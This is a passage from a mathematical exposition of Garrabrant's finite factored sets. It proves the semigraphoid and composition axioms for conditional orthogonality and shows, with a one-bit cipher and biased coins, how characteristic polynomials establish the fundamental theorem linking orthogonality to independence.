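Suppose a sender and a receiver share a secret key K, a single bit they chose by tossing a fair coin. To send a one-bit message M, the sender transmits the ciphertext C, which is 0 if M and K are equal and 1 if they differ. This operation is called exclusive-or and written ⊕, so C = M ⊕ K. The receiver recovers the message by computing M = C ⊕ K. Garrabrant and colleagues give this example with a longer message and a key of random bits, but one bit is enough here.

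The factors are M and K. These are the four outcomes of two coins again, and C records whether the coins differ:

| What we know | History of M | History of K | History of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | M | K | M, K |
| The message | none | K | K |
| The key | M | none | M |
| The ciphertext | M, K | M, K | none |

Each row is the same whether the known bit is 0 or 1.

### Where the axioms come from

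*Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* (Dawid, 1979) showed that a few simple properties of conditional independence can organise much of statistics. In 1985, Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz found that separation in graphs follows rules of the same form. In a graph without arrows, for example, Z separates X from Y when every path between them passes through Z. Pearl and Paz called relations that follow such rules graphoids.

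*Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) calls a relation a semigraphoid if it obeys four axioms: symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction. A graphoid also obeys a fifth, intersection. The independences of any probability distribution form a semigraphoid. Pearl and Paz conjectured that every other general property of conditional independence follows from the four axioms, but Studený refuted this and later proved that no finite list of axioms is enough. The four axioms are still enough to derive every consequence of the particular lists of independences that define causal graphs.

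Garrabrant proves that conditional orthogonality is a compositional semigraphoid, which means that it obeys the four axioms and also composition. For any variables X, Y, Z and W in a finite factored set:

- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z. The order in which we name two orthogonal variables doesn't matter.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z. A variable that is orthogonal to a pair is orthogonal to each member of the pair.
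- Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W). A variable that is orthogonal to a pair is still orthogonal to one member after we learn the other.
- Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z. If X is orthogonal to Y, and also to W once we know Y, then it is orthogonal to the pair.
- Composition: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z, then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z. A variable that is orthogonal to two variables separately is orthogonal to the pair.

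The sentences in words leave out Z, which we know throughout.

Pearl and colleagues consider weak union and contraction the essence of the original axioms. Together they mean that learning an irrelevant fact doesn't change the relevance of anything else. By weak union, what was irrelevant stays irrelevant, and by contraction, what was relevant stays relevant. Weak union applies only if X is orthogonal to Y and the learned fact together, not just to Y. In the cipher, the message is orthogonal to the key but becomes entangled with it when we learn the ciphertext. This is consistent with weak union, because the message isn't orthogonal to the key and the ciphertext together.

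The usual axioms are about disjoint sets of variables, combined by union. Garrabrant uses partitions, combined by common refinement, and his variables can overlap or even be equal, so the axioms also apply to variables that are functions of others. Let X be Bob's reading, Y Charlie's error, Z Alice's height and W Charlie's reading. Bob's reading is orthogonal to Charlie's error given the height. The height and Charlie's error determine Charlie's reading, so Bob's reading is orthogonal to Charlie's reading given the height and the error. By contraction, Bob's reading is orthogonal to Charlie's error and reading together, given the height. By decomposition, the two readings are orthogonal given the height. We already knew this from the histories, but with the axioms it follows from simpler facts.

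### Learning an orthogonal variable

Three of the axioms have short proofs. Symmetry holds because two histories share the same factors whichever we name first. Decomposition and composition follow from the union rule for joint variables, which also holds on events:

h(Y ∨ W|z) = h(Y|z) ∪ h(W|z).

The history of X on z shares no factor with this union if and only if it shares none with either part. The forward direction is decomposition, and the converse is composition.

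For weak union and contraction, we have to know what happens to a history when we learn another variable. Garrabrant's Lemma 1 covers the case where the two variables are orthogonal. If X and Y are orthogonal on an event E, then

h(X|y ∩ E) = h(X|E)

for every value y of Y that is possible on E. So learning Y leaves the history of X unchanged.

In the cipher, the history of the message is {M} before and after we learn the key. Learning the ciphertext, which is entangled with the message, changes the history to {M, K}. Two variables can be entangled even if learning one leaves the other's history unchanged. For example, the message and the key together have the history {M, K} before and after we learn the ciphertext, but they are entangled with it.

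To prove the lemma, let H be the history of X on E and G the history of Y on E, which have no factor in common. Take two outcomes s and t in E for which Y has the value y, and form χ_H(s, t), which has the values of s on H and those of t on all other factors. Since H generates X on E, this outcome is in E and has the same value of X as s. It has the values of t on G, so its value of Y is y. H therefore still generates X after we learn that Y = y, so the history of X cannot grow.

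We still have to show that the history cannot shrink. Let D be the history of X after we learn y. We have just shown that D is contained in H, so D and G have no factor in common. Let s and t be any two outcomes in E, and let r be an outcome in E with the value y.

1. In both s and t, replace the values of the factors in G with those of r. Both outcomes stay in E and now have the value y. Their values of X don't change, because no factor in H has changed.
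2. Mix the two new outcomes along D, taking the factors in D from the one that came from s. Since both have the value y, the result stays in E and has the same value of X as s.
3. Replace the values of the factors in G with those of t. The result is still in E, and X is again unchanged.

The final outcome has the values of s on D and those of t elsewhere, so it is χ_D(s, t). D therefore generates X on all of E. Since H is the smallest set that does so, D contains H, and the two are equal.

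### The history of a joint variable in two stages

Garrabrant's Lemma 2 finds the history of a joint variable by looking at X first and then at Y given each value of X. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the values of X, then

h(X ∨ Y) = h(X) ∪ h(Y|x₁) ∪ h(Y|x₂) ∪ …

The same formula holds on any event E if we restrict every term to E.

The history of the message is {M}, and the history of the ciphertext given either message is {K}, so the history of the two together is {M, K}. In the less obvious selector example, the variable W copies one coin if S = 0 and another if S = 1. The history of S is {S}, and conditioning on each value of S adds the coin that W copies, so the history of S and W together contains all three coins.

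Lemma 2 also limits how much a history can grow. After we learn a value of X, the history of Y is contained in h(X ∨ Y), the union of the original histories of X and Y. Learning the ciphertext can add the key to the message's history only because the ciphertext depends on the key.

Every set on the right of the formula is contained in the set on the left. X is coarser than X ∨ Y, so its history is contained in that of X ∨ Y. Learning a value of X only rules out some values of X ∨ Y, which never makes the history of X ∨ Y grow. Given that value, X ∨ Y distinguishes the same outcomes as Y, so the history of Y given that value is also contained in the history of X ∨ Y.

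For the other direction, we need to show that the factors on the right generate X ∨ Y. They fix its value, because the factors in h(X) fix X and the remaining ones fix Y for that value of X. This is enough on the full outcome set, but on an event E we also have to check that mixtures stay in E.

Suppose first that X has only two values on E, x₀ and x₁. Let G be the history of X on E, and let D₀ and D₁ be the histories of Y given x₀ and x₁. Take an outcome s with the value x₀ and any other outcome t in E. We can't simply mix them along D₁, because we only know that this works when both outcomes have the value x₁. Garrabrant's proof gets around this as follows:

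1. Choose an outcome r with the value x₁, and copy its values on G into both s and t. Both now have the value x₁.
2. Mix the new outcomes along D₁. The result stays in E and has the value x₁.
3. Copy the values of s on G into the result, which now has the value x₀. It agrees with s on G and D₁, and with t on all other factors.
4. Mix s with this outcome along D₀. Both have the value x₀, so the result stays in E, keeps the value x₀ and has the same value of Y as s.

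The final outcome matches s on G, D₀ and D₁ and matches t everywhere else. The same steps work with x₀ and x₁ exchanged, so the union of the three sets generates X ∨ Y on E. When X has more than two values, Garrabrant compares each value with all the others together and combines the results using the union rule.

### Weak union and contraction

For weak union, suppose that X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z. Take a value z of Z and a value w of W that can occur together. By decomposition, X is orthogonal to W on z, so by Lemma 1 the history of X doesn't change when we learn w. By Lemma 2, the history of Y after we learn w is contained in h(Y ∨ W|z), which has no factor in common with the history of X. So X and Y are orthogonal given Z and W.

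For contraction, suppose that X is orthogonal to Y given Z, and to W given Z and Y. By Lemma 2, the history of Y ∨ W on z is the union of h(Y|z) and the histories of W after we also learn each value y of Y. By the first assumption, the history of X on z shares no factor with h(Y|z), so by Lemma 1 it stays the same after we learn y. By the second assumption, that history also shares no factor with the history of W after we learn y. Since this holds for every y, X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z.

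Garrabrant and colleagues prove the four semigraphoid axioms without these lemmas. They use the fundamental theorem, by which two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given it in every product distribution (one in which the factors are independent). Conditional independence satisfies the four axioms in each of these distributions, so orthogonality does too. This argument doesn't work for composition, which can fail in a single distribution, so they prove composition from histories.

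### How the cipher breaks composition

The message is independent of the key, since the sender and receiver chose the key by tossing a coin. The message is also independent of the ciphertext because, whatever the message is, one value of the key gives the ciphertext 0 and the other gives 1, so each ciphertext has probability 1/2. Someone who intercepts only the ciphertext therefore learns nothing about the message, but someone who also has the key can work it out.

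Suppose the message is 1 with probability 0.9. When the key is 0, the ciphertext is 1 only if the message is 1, so the probability that the key is 0 and the ciphertext is 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the message were independent of the key and ciphertext together, the probability that the message is 1, the key is 0 and the ciphertext is 1 would be 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, but it is 0.45. So the message is independent of the key and of the ciphertext, but not of the pair, and composition fails.

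Contraction holds here because it applies only if the message is independent of the ciphertext given the key, and someone with the key can recover the message from the ciphertext.

This example doesn't violate composition for orthogonality, because the message and the ciphertext are entangled, just as a coin is entangled with whether it matches another coin. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that two variables are independent when neither provides information about the other, and orthogonal when they don't depend on the same source of randomness. The ciphertext provides no information about the message only because the key is fair. If the key were 1 with probability 0.6, seeing a ciphertext of 1 would lower the probability that the message is 1 from 0.9 to about 0.86.

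Composition also implies that if every two variables in a collection are orthogonal, each variable is orthogonal to all the others together. This is because a history that shares no factor with any of the other histories is also disjoint from their union. Probabilistic independence lacks this property. If the message is 0 or 1 with equal probability, any two of the message, key and ciphertext are independent, but the three are not independent together.

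Mayer proves that composition and the semigraphoid axioms also hold when there are infinitely many factors. In 2021, Garrabrant had considered three possible definitions of orthogonality for that case. He was most optimistic about one that merges the factors into finitely many groups, because he conjectured that it could satisfy these axioms and that the other two could not.

### Three copies of one coin

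The intersection axiom, which graphoids obey, is:

if X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W) and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z.

In words, if Y is irrelevant to X once we know W, and W is irrelevant to X once we know Y, then Y and W together are irrelevant to X.

Suppose someone tosses a coin and writes the result on three cards, X, Y and W. Let Z be trivial, so we know nothing else. Once we read W, X and Y are constant, so they are orthogonal given W. For the same reason, X and W are orthogonal given Y. But X is not orthogonal to Y and W together, because all three depend on the coin. The axiom therefore fails for orthogonality.

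It fails for probability too. Knowing any one card determines the other two, so both conditional independences hold. But if the coin lands heads with probability 1/2, all three cards show heads with probability 1/2, while independence between X and the other two would require that probability to be 1/4.

The three cards are the same partition, and Garrabrant and colleagues state the axiom only for different Y and W. To make the cards differ, we can toss two more coins and add the result of one to card Y and the result of the other to card W. Either of these cards still fixes X, so the axiom fails as before.

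Pearl and colleagues note that probability obeys the intersection axiom if every combination of values has positive probability. To see why, let Z be trivial again. The two conditions give

P(x|w) = P(x|y and w) = P(x|y)

whenever y and w can occur together. If every y can occur with every w, all these probabilities must be equal, so neither Y nor W tells us anything about X. With the original three cards, heads on Y never occurs with tails on W, so the probability of X given heads can differ from its probability given tails. Garrabrant and colleagues want to allow such impossible combinations, because they arise whenever one variable is a function of another.

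d-separation always obeys the intersection axiom, so no graph with one node for each card can represent all the independences between them. It also obeys composition, because an active path from X to a pair of nodes must end at one of them. The axioms compare as follows:

| Axiom | Independence in a distribution | d-separation | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Decomposition | yes | yes | yes |
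| Weak union | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction | yes | yes | yes |
| Composition | not always | yes | yes |
| Intersection | not always | yes | not always |

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that, judged by these axioms, orthogonality is closer to probabilistic independence than d-separation is, since it differs only on composition.

### The uniform distribution on four outcomes

Because of that difference, factored sets can't reproduce the independences of every distribution. Suppose again that the message and the key are both fair, so that each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4 and any two of M, K and C are independent. If a factored set reproduced these independences, M would be orthogonal to K and to C, and by composition to K and C together. But K and C together determine M, so by decomposition M would be orthogonal to itself. Only constants are orthogonal to themselves, and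 M is not constant, so no factored set can reproduce all these independences. Adding hidden factors doesn't help, because composition holds however many factors there are.

The argument uses only two of the three independences, and any two are enough, because any two share a variable. A factored set can therefore reproduce at most one of the three, and we have to treat the others as coincidences. Making the message biased doesn't solve the problem, because the message is still independent of both the key and the ciphertext.

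The choice matters when we try to infer order in time. Garrabrant's argument about two bits and whether they are equal implies that if two of these three variables are orthogonal, both are strictly before the third. So K is strictly before C if we infer that M and K are orthogonal, but C is strictly before K if we infer that M and C are orthogonal. These conclusions contradict each other, and the uniform distribution supports both inferences equally.

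Garrabrant calls the uniform distribution a "major obstacle" to one use he had in mind. In 2016, he and his colleagues published logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to logical sentences, including ones that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He hoped to use these probabilities to infer which logical facts depend on which others. A reasoner that has not calculated two distant digits of π might give each digit a probability of 1/2 of being even and treat the two as independent. Whether the digits have the same parity is then independent of each digit, just as the ciphertext is independent of the message and of the key. The equal probabilities here result from the reasoner's ignorance, not from a rare coincidence. Garrabrant expects the uniform distribution to appear many times in logical induction, at least approximately, and writes that it is not clear how to infer causes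 when it does.

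## Why orthogonal variables are independent, shown with biased coins

In the cipher, the message and the key are independent whatever their probabilities, but the independence of the message and the ciphertext relies on the key being fair. Of these two pairs, only the message and the key are orthogonal. By the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities.

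### Product distributions

A product distribution on a finite factored set is a probability distribution in which the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of its factor values:

P(s) = the product of P([s]_b) over all factors b,

where [s]_b is the part of b that contains the outcome s. For two coins that show 0 or 1, this means that P(01) is the probability that the first coin shows 0 times the probability that the second shows 1, and likewise for the other three outcomes. In other words, the factors are mutually independent.

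A product distribution on two coins is determined by two numbers, the probability p that the first coin shows 1 and the probability q that the second does. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, so the product distributions correspond to the points of a square. An arbitrary distribution on the four outcomes has three free numbers, since the four probabilities must sum to 1. Some of these distributions are not product distributions. For example, if 00 and 11 each have probability 1/2, both coins are fair, but P(01) is 0 instead of the 1/4 that a product distribution would give.

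Suppose the first coin is fair and the second always matches it. This is not a product distribution if the factors are the two coins, but it is one if the factors are the first coin and whether the coins match, since the match is certain and therefore independent of the first coin. If the complete outcome is the only factor, every distribution is a product distribution. So the factorization determines which distributions we have to consider.

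The fundamental theorem, in Garrabrant's version, states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every product distribution,

P(x and z) P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) P(z)

for all values x, y and z. This is the equation for conditional independence without fractions.

By the theorem, X and Y are orthogonal given Z only if they are independent given Z in every product distribution, so a single distribution in which they are dependent given Z is enough to show that they are entangled given Z. Entangled variables can still be independent in some product distributions. For example, the message and the ciphertext are independent when the key is fair, even though they are entangled.

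Garrabrant and colleagues call the two halves of the theorem soundness and completeness, the usual terms for the corresponding theorem about d-separation. Soundness means that orthogonality implies independence in every product distribution. Completeness, the converse, is harder to prove.

With infinitely many outcomes, we need to restrict which product distributions we consider. Mayer fixes a reference distribution and considers only product distributions that give probability zero to every event with probability zero under the reference. With finitely many outcomes, a uniform reference distribution excludes no product distributions, because it gives every outcome a positive probability.

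### Characteristic polynomials

Garrabrant's proof replaces probabilities with symbols, so that one calculation covers all product distributions. The symbols a₀ and a₁ stand for the two parts of the first coin, "shows 0" and "shows 1", and c₀ and c₁ stand for the parts of the second. The outcome 01 corresponds to the product a₀c₁.

The characteristic polynomial of an event E, written Q(E), is the sum of these products over the outcomes in E. In general,

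Q(E) = the sum, over all outcomes s in E, of the product of [s]_b over all factors b.

For the coins, this gives:

| Event | Outcomes | Characteristic polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 00, 01, 10, 11 | (a₀ + a₁)(c₀ + c₁) |
| First coin shows 0 | 00, 01 | a₀(c₀ + c₁) |
| Match | 00, 11 | a₀c₀ + a₁c₁ |
| First coin shows 0 and match | 00 | a₀c₀ |
| Impossible event | none | 0 |

If we replace each symbol with the probability of the part it stands for, the polynomial gives the probability of the event. For example, if the first coin shows 0 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.6, the coins match with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. This works because each term becomes the probability of one outcome in the event, and these probabilities add up to the probability of the event.

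The polynomials give the correct probability for every event only if the distribution is a product distribution. If two coins land 00 or 11 with probability 1/2 each, the polynomial for a match gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, but the true probability is 1.

We don't simplify a₀(c₀ + c₁) to a₀, even though c₀ + c₁ becomes 1 when we insert probabilities. Every term then contains exactly one part of each factor, so we can read an event's outcomes off its polynomial, and different events always have different polynomials.

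### Splitting a polynomial

For a set C of factors, let Q_C(E) be the polynomial we get by keeping only the parts of each outcome in E that belong to factors in C, then adding the resulting products, counting each distinct product once. If C contains only the first coin and E is the whole outcome set, Q_C(E) is a₀ + a₁. Two outcomes give a₀, but it appears only once in the sum.

Garrabrant proves a rule for multiplying these smaller polynomials. Let R be the set of factors outside C. Suppose we take the values of the factors in C from any outcome in E and the values of those in R from any outcome in F, and the outcomes we can build this way make up an event G. Then

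Q(G) = Q_C(E) × Q_R(F).

Multiplying out the right side pairs each term of the first polynomial with each term of the second exactly once. Each pair gives one value for every factor, so it describes exactly one outcome of G.

If E satisfies the rectangle condition for C, the set of all mixtures of its outcomes is E itself, so Q(E) = Q_C(E) × Q_R(E). The whole outcome set satisfies the condition, and its polynomial is the product of (a₀ + a₁) and (c₀ + c₁). The event that the coins match doesn't satisfy it. Its two smaller polynomials are also (a₀ + a₁) and (c₀ + c₁), but their product has two extra terms, a₀c₁ and a₁c₀, for the mixtures outside the event.

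### The proof that orthogonality implies independence

Suppose X and Y are orthogonal given Z, and let x, y and z be any values of X, Y and Z. Let C be the history of X on z, and let R be the set of all the other factors. Because every history is a generating set, C generates X on z.

R satisfies the rectangle condition on z because C does. The histories of X and Y on z have no factor in common, so R contains the whole history of Y, and the factors in R therefore fix the value of Y on z. Together, these two facts mean that R generates Y on z.

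We can now split the polynomials of all four events in the equation:

1. z satisfies the rectangle condition for C, so Q(z) = Q_C(z) × Q_R(z).
2. If we take an outcome in which both x and z hold and replace its values on R with those of another outcome in z, the result stays in z and X keeps the value x. So Q(x and z) = Q_C(x and z) × Q_R(z).
3. In the same way, replacing the values on C leaves Y unchanged, so Q(y and z) = Q_C(z) × Q_R(y and z).
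4. If we take the values on C from an outcome with x and z, and the values on R from an outcome with y and z, the result is in z and has both values x and y. Every outcome in which x, y and z all hold arises this way, since we can mix it with itself. So Q(x and y and z) = Q_C(x and z) × Q_R(y and z).

Multiplying the first polynomial by the fourth gives the same four smaller polynomials as multiplying the second by the third:

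Q(z) Q(x and y and z) = Q(x and z) Q(y and z).

Inserting the probabilities from any product distribution turns this into the equation for conditional independence, which completes the proof. If one of the events is impossible, its polynomial is 0 and the argument still works.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a shorter argument without polynomials. They write each of the four events as a product of two sets, one for C and one for R, and multiply the probabilities of those sets. The polynomials are more useful when variables are entangled, because they can show which probabilities would make the two sides equal.

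### Two measurements of one height

Bob's and Charlie's readings of Alice's height are orthogonal given the height, so we can use them to check the proof. Suppose now that each error is either 0 or 1, which keeps the polynomials short. Let h₀ and h₁ stand for heights of 170 and 171 centimetres, e₀ and e₁ for Bob's two possible errors, and f₀ and f₁ for Charlie's.

Let z be the event that Alice is 170 centimetres tall, x the event that Bob reads 170, and y the event that Charlie reads 171. Given z, Bob's error must be 0 for x to hold and Charlie's must be 1 for y to hold:

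| Event | Characteristic polynomial |
|---|---|
| z | h₀(e₀ + e₁)(f₀ + f₁) |
| x and z | h₀e₀(f₀ + f₁) |
| y and z | h₀(e₀ + e₁)f₁ |
| x and y and z | h₀e₀f₁ |

The first polynomial times the last equals h₀²e₀f₁(e₀ + e₁)(f₀ + f₁), and so does the second times the third. In the proof, C contains only Bob's error, and R contains Charlie's error. R also contains the height, because the height is in neither reading's history once we know it, and the proof puts such factors in R.

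For example, suppose Alice is 170 centimetres tall with probability 0.5, Bob's error is 1 with probability 0.3, and Charlie's is 1 with probability 0.2. The four probabilities, in the order of the table, are then 0.5, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.07, and 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035. Other readings only require exchanging e₀ and e₁ or f₀ and f₁, and h₁ replaces h₀ if Alice is 171 centimetres tall.

Without conditioning on the height, the equation fails. Bob reads 170 only if Alice is 170 centimetres tall, and Charlie reads 172 only if she is 171, so both can't happen, and the polynomial for both events together is 0. But the polynomials for the two separate events multiply to

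h₀h₁e₀f₁(e₀ + e₁)(f₀ + f₁),

which is positive whenever both heights and all the errors are possible. So no choice of positive probabilities makes the two readings independent.

### The first coin and a match

With the polynomials, we can find out exactly when the first coin is independent of whether the coins match. Let x be the event that the first coin shows 0 and y the event that the coins match. We condition on nothing, so z is the whole outcome set. The polynomials are in the table for the two coins, and the difference between the two sides is

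Q(z) Q(x and y) − Q(x) Q(y)
= (a₀ + a₁)(c₀ + c₁)a₀c₀ − a₀(c₀ + c₁)(a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)
= a₀a₁(c₀ + c₁)(c₀ − c₁).

The other combinations of values give the same difference, up to sign. The difference is not the zero polynomial, but it equals zero for certain probabilities. Since c₀ + c₁ = 1 when the variables are probabilities, this happens only if a₀ or a₁ is 0, or if c₀ = c₁. The first coin is therefore independent of whether the coins match only if the second coin is fair or the first coin is certain to land one way.

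Suppose that the second coin shows 0 with probability 0.51. The coins then match with probability 0.51 if the first coin shows 0, and 0.49 if it shows 1. If the first coin is fair, the probability that it shows 0 and the coins match is 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255, but independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005, as the formula gives.

Garrabrant and colleagues use almost the same example, but they bias the wrong coin. They start with two fair coins, let the first show 0 with probability 51%, and conclude that the first coin is no longer independent of whether the coins match. But if the second coin is still fair, the probability of a match is 1/2 whatever the first coin shows, so the two remain independent. The bias makes a match depend on the second coin instead. Their general point, that the independence relies on exact probabilities, is correct, and biasing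 the second coin rather than the first would show it.

### Accidental independence

An independence is accidental if it holds in some product distribution although the variables are not orthogonal. In the square of product distributions for two coins, the first coin is accidentally independent of a match along three lines: the two edges where p is 0 or 1, and the middle line where q = 1/2. Lines have no area, so a point picked at random from the square has probability zero of landing on one of these three. In mathematical terms, the lines have measure zero.

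For two coins, we can list every accidental independence, including conditional ones and those involving other partitions. Suppose first that neither coin is certain, so all four outcomes have positive probability. Two variables that both vary can be independent only if every value of one can occur with every value of the other, which takes at least four outcomes. Conditioning on a variable that splits the outcomes leaves at most three in each part, so it can't produce an accidental independence. On all four outcomes, the only pairs that meet this condition are the two coins, which are orthogonal, and each coin paired with whether they match. The accidental cases inside the square are therefore the lines p = 1/2 and q = 1/2. On the edges of the square, one coin is certain, so it is independent of everything, including itself.

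Larger factored sets can have more complicated accidental cases, but these always have measure zero too. Suppose X and Y are entangled given Z. By the converse half of the theorem, they are dependent given Z under some product distribution P, so the equation fails for some values x, y and z. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if we move in a straight line from P towards any other product distribution, changing each factor's probabilities at a constant rate, the probability of any event is a polynomial in the distance moved, with degree at most n for n factors. Each side of the equation is a product of two such probabilities, so the difference between the sides is a polynomial of degree at most 2n.

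This difference isn't zero at P, so it can be zero at no more than 2n points on any line through P. The accidental cases therefore have zero length on each of these lines. Together the lines cover all the product distributions, so the accidental cases have zero volume. For the two coins, the limit is four points per line, although a line through a point where the first coin and a match are dependent can meet the three accidental lines at most three times.

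A finite set has finitely many partitions, so there are finitely many choices of X, Y and Z. A union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero. Almost every product distribution therefore has no accidental independences.

Garrabrant and colleagues use these lines to strengthen the converse. If X and Y are independent given Z in every product distribution within some distance of a given one, however small, they are independent given Z in all product distributions. To rule out an accident, we would only have to vary the coins' probabilities throughout a small disc rather than the whole square.

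### What this means for inference

The measure-zero result gives a reason to treat an observed independence as evidence of orthogonality. In the example of grue and bleen, the frequencies of the coloured symbols made number independent of grueness but not of colour. If number and grueness are the factors, they are independent whatever the probabilities are. Someone could also produce these frequencies by choosing the colour first, but they would have to make 82% of the symbols green, and then choose a zero with probability 1/82 if the symbol is green and 1/2 if it is blue.

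In this procedure, number and grueness are independent only if the three probabilities have special values. If the probability of a zero among blue symbols were 0.6 instead of 0.5, 1% of all symbols would still be grue zeros, but independence would require the share of zeros times the share of grue symbols, which is 11.8% × 8.2%, or about 0.97%. The possible values of the three probabilities fill a cube, and those that make number and grueness independent form only a surface in it. If we consider both procedures possible and have no reason to expect those special values, exact independence is strong evidence for the procedure that has number and grueness as factors.

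But sometimes we have a reason to expect special values. People make coins fair on purpose, and the sender in the cipher needs a fair key. The argument assumes that the probabilities could have fallen anywhere in the cube or square, with no weight concentrated on particular lines or surfaces. A process that favours equal probabilities violates this assumption, which is why the uniform distribution is a problem for Garrabrant's hope of inferring causes among logical facts.

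Data also can't show that two variables are exactly independent. If the first coin is fair and the second shows 0 with probability 0.51, the coins match with probability 0.51 when the first shows 0 and 0.49 when it shows 1. It takes about 10,000 tosses of both coins before the expected difference between these two match rates is twice its standard error. With much less data, whether the coins match will often look independent of the first coin. The points where q is between 0.49 and 0.51 make up 2% of the square's area, so accidental near-independence, unlike exact accidental independence, doesn't have measure zero.

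## Why independence in every distribution implies orthogonality

We still have to prove the converse half of the fundamental theorem, that if X and Y are independent given Z in every product distribution, then they are orthogonal given Z. Garrabrant proves it by factoring characteristic polynomials, much as we factor whole numbers into primes.

### Factoring the polynomial of an event

Toss three coins that show 0 or 1, and let z be the event that the first two match. It contains the outcomes 000, 001, 110 and 111. Let a₀ and a₁ stand for the two parts of the first coin, c₀ and c₁ for those of the second, and d₀ and d₁ for those of the third. The characteristic polynomial of z is

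Q(z) = a₀c₀d₀ + a₀c₀d₁ + a₁c₁d₀ + a₁c₁d₁
= (a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)(d₀ + d₁).

A polynomial is irreducible if we can't write it as a product of two polynomials that both contain symbols. Both brackets are irreducible. We call them divisors of Q(z), because "factor" already means one of the coins. They correspond to the blocks of z, which are the smallest non-empty sets of factors that satisfy the rectangle condition. The event links the first two coins to each other but not to the third, so its blocks are {1, 2} and {3}.

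The same correspondence holds for every non-empty event E. Suppose Q(E) is the product of two polynomials, p and q.

1. No symbol is in both p and q. If a₀ were in both, their product would contain a₀², but characteristic polynomials contain no squares.
2. Each term of p times each term of q therefore gives a different term of Q(E), and nothing cancels. Every term of Q(E) has the coefficient 1, so we can rescale p and q until all their coefficients are 1 as well.
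3. The symbols of one coin are all in p or all in q. If a₀ were in p and a₁ in q, some term of Q(E) would contain a₀a₁, and the first coin would show both 0 and 1 in the same outcome.

Let C be the set of coins whose symbols are in p, and R the set of the other coins. Then p is Q_C(E), the polynomial that keeps only the parts belonging to C, and q is Q_R(E). Their product has one term for every mixture that takes the values on C from one outcome in E and the values on R from another. Since the product is Q(E), all these mixtures are in E, so C satisfies the rectangle condition. Conversely, we already know that the rectangle condition lets us split the polynomial, and we can keep splitting until each piece belongs to a single block.

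For example, the event that three coins show an even number of heads has only one block, {1, 2, 3}. Its polynomial, a₀c₀d₀ + a₀c₁d₁ + a₁c₀d₁ + a₁c₁d₀, is therefore irreducible, though this is hard to see from the formula.

### Finding histories by division

We can also use polynomials to find the history of a variable X on z. A block K is outside this history exactly when its polynomial, Q_K(z), divides Q(x and z) for every value x of X.

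Suppose first that Q_K(z) divides Q(x and z), and let R be the set of factors outside K. By the splitting argument above,

Q(x and z) = Q_K(z) × Q_R(x and z).

The right side has a term for every way to combine K's values from an outcome in z with the other values from an outcome in z where X = x. So if we take an outcome in z where X = x and replace K's values with those of any other outcome in z, the result is still in z and X still equals x. If this is true for every x, then R generates X on z, and K is outside the history.

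Now suppose K is outside the history H. Since H generates X on z, the polynomial Q(x and z) is the product of Q_H(x and z) and the polynomial of z for the factors outside H. K is one of the blocks that make up those factors, so Q_K(z) divides the second polynomial and therefore Q(x and z).

For the three coins, given that the first two match, the test gives:

| Variable | Polynomials of its two values | Does a₀c₀ + a₁c₁ divide both? | Does d₀ + d₁ divide both? | History |
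|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin 1 | a₀c₀(d₀ + d₁), a₁c₁(d₀ + d₁) | no | yes | 1, 2 |
| Coin 2 | a₀c₀(d₀ + d₁), a₁c₁(d₀ + d₁) | no | yes | 1, 2 |
| Coin 3 | (a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)d₀, (a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)d₁ | yes | no | 3 |
| Do coins 1 and 3 match? | a₀c₀d₀ + a₁c₁d₁, a₀c₀d₁ + a₁c₁d₀ | no | no | 1, 2, 3 |
| Do coins 1 and 2 match? | (a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)(d₀ + d₁), 0 | yes | yes | none |

We can show that d₀ + d₁ does not divide a₀c₀d₀ + a₁c₁d₁ by substituting d₀ = 1 and d₁ = −1. Then d₀ + d₁ is 0, so any multiple of it must be 0 too. But a₀c₀d₀ + a₁c₁d₁ becomes a₀c₀ − a₁c₁, which isn't 0 in general. The number −1 is not a probability, but we can substitute any numbers into a polynomial.

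### From probabilities to polynomials

Suppose that X and Y are independent given Z in every product distribution. For any values x, y and z, let

G = Q(x and z) Q(y and z) − Q(x and y and z) Q(z).

G is 0 whenever we replace its symbols with the probabilities of a product distribution. We want to conclude that G is the zero polynomial, which means that all its terms cancel. This needs an argument, because other polynomials can also be 0 for all such probabilities. For example, a₀ + a₁ − 1 is 0 whenever a₀ and a₁ are the probabilities of a coin's two sides, since these add up to 1.

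G can't behave like this, because each of its terms contains exactly two symbols from every factor. If we multiply all of one factor's symbols by a number, we therefore multiply G by the square of that number. We can start with any positive values for the symbols and divide each factor's values by their sum to get probabilities. For example, a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 6 become 1/4 and 3/4, which multiplies G by 1/64. Once we have done this for every factor, the values describe a product distribution, so G is 0. Since we only multiplied G by positive numbers, it was already 0 at the values we started with, so G is 0 for all positive inputs.

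A polynomial in one variable that has infinitely many roots is the zero polynomial. With several variables, we can hold all but one of them fixed. As a polynomial in the remaining variable, G then has infinitely many roots, so its coefficients are 0. These coefficients are themselves polynomials in the other variables and are 0 for all positive inputs, so we can repeat the argument until no variables are left. G is therefore the zero polynomial, and

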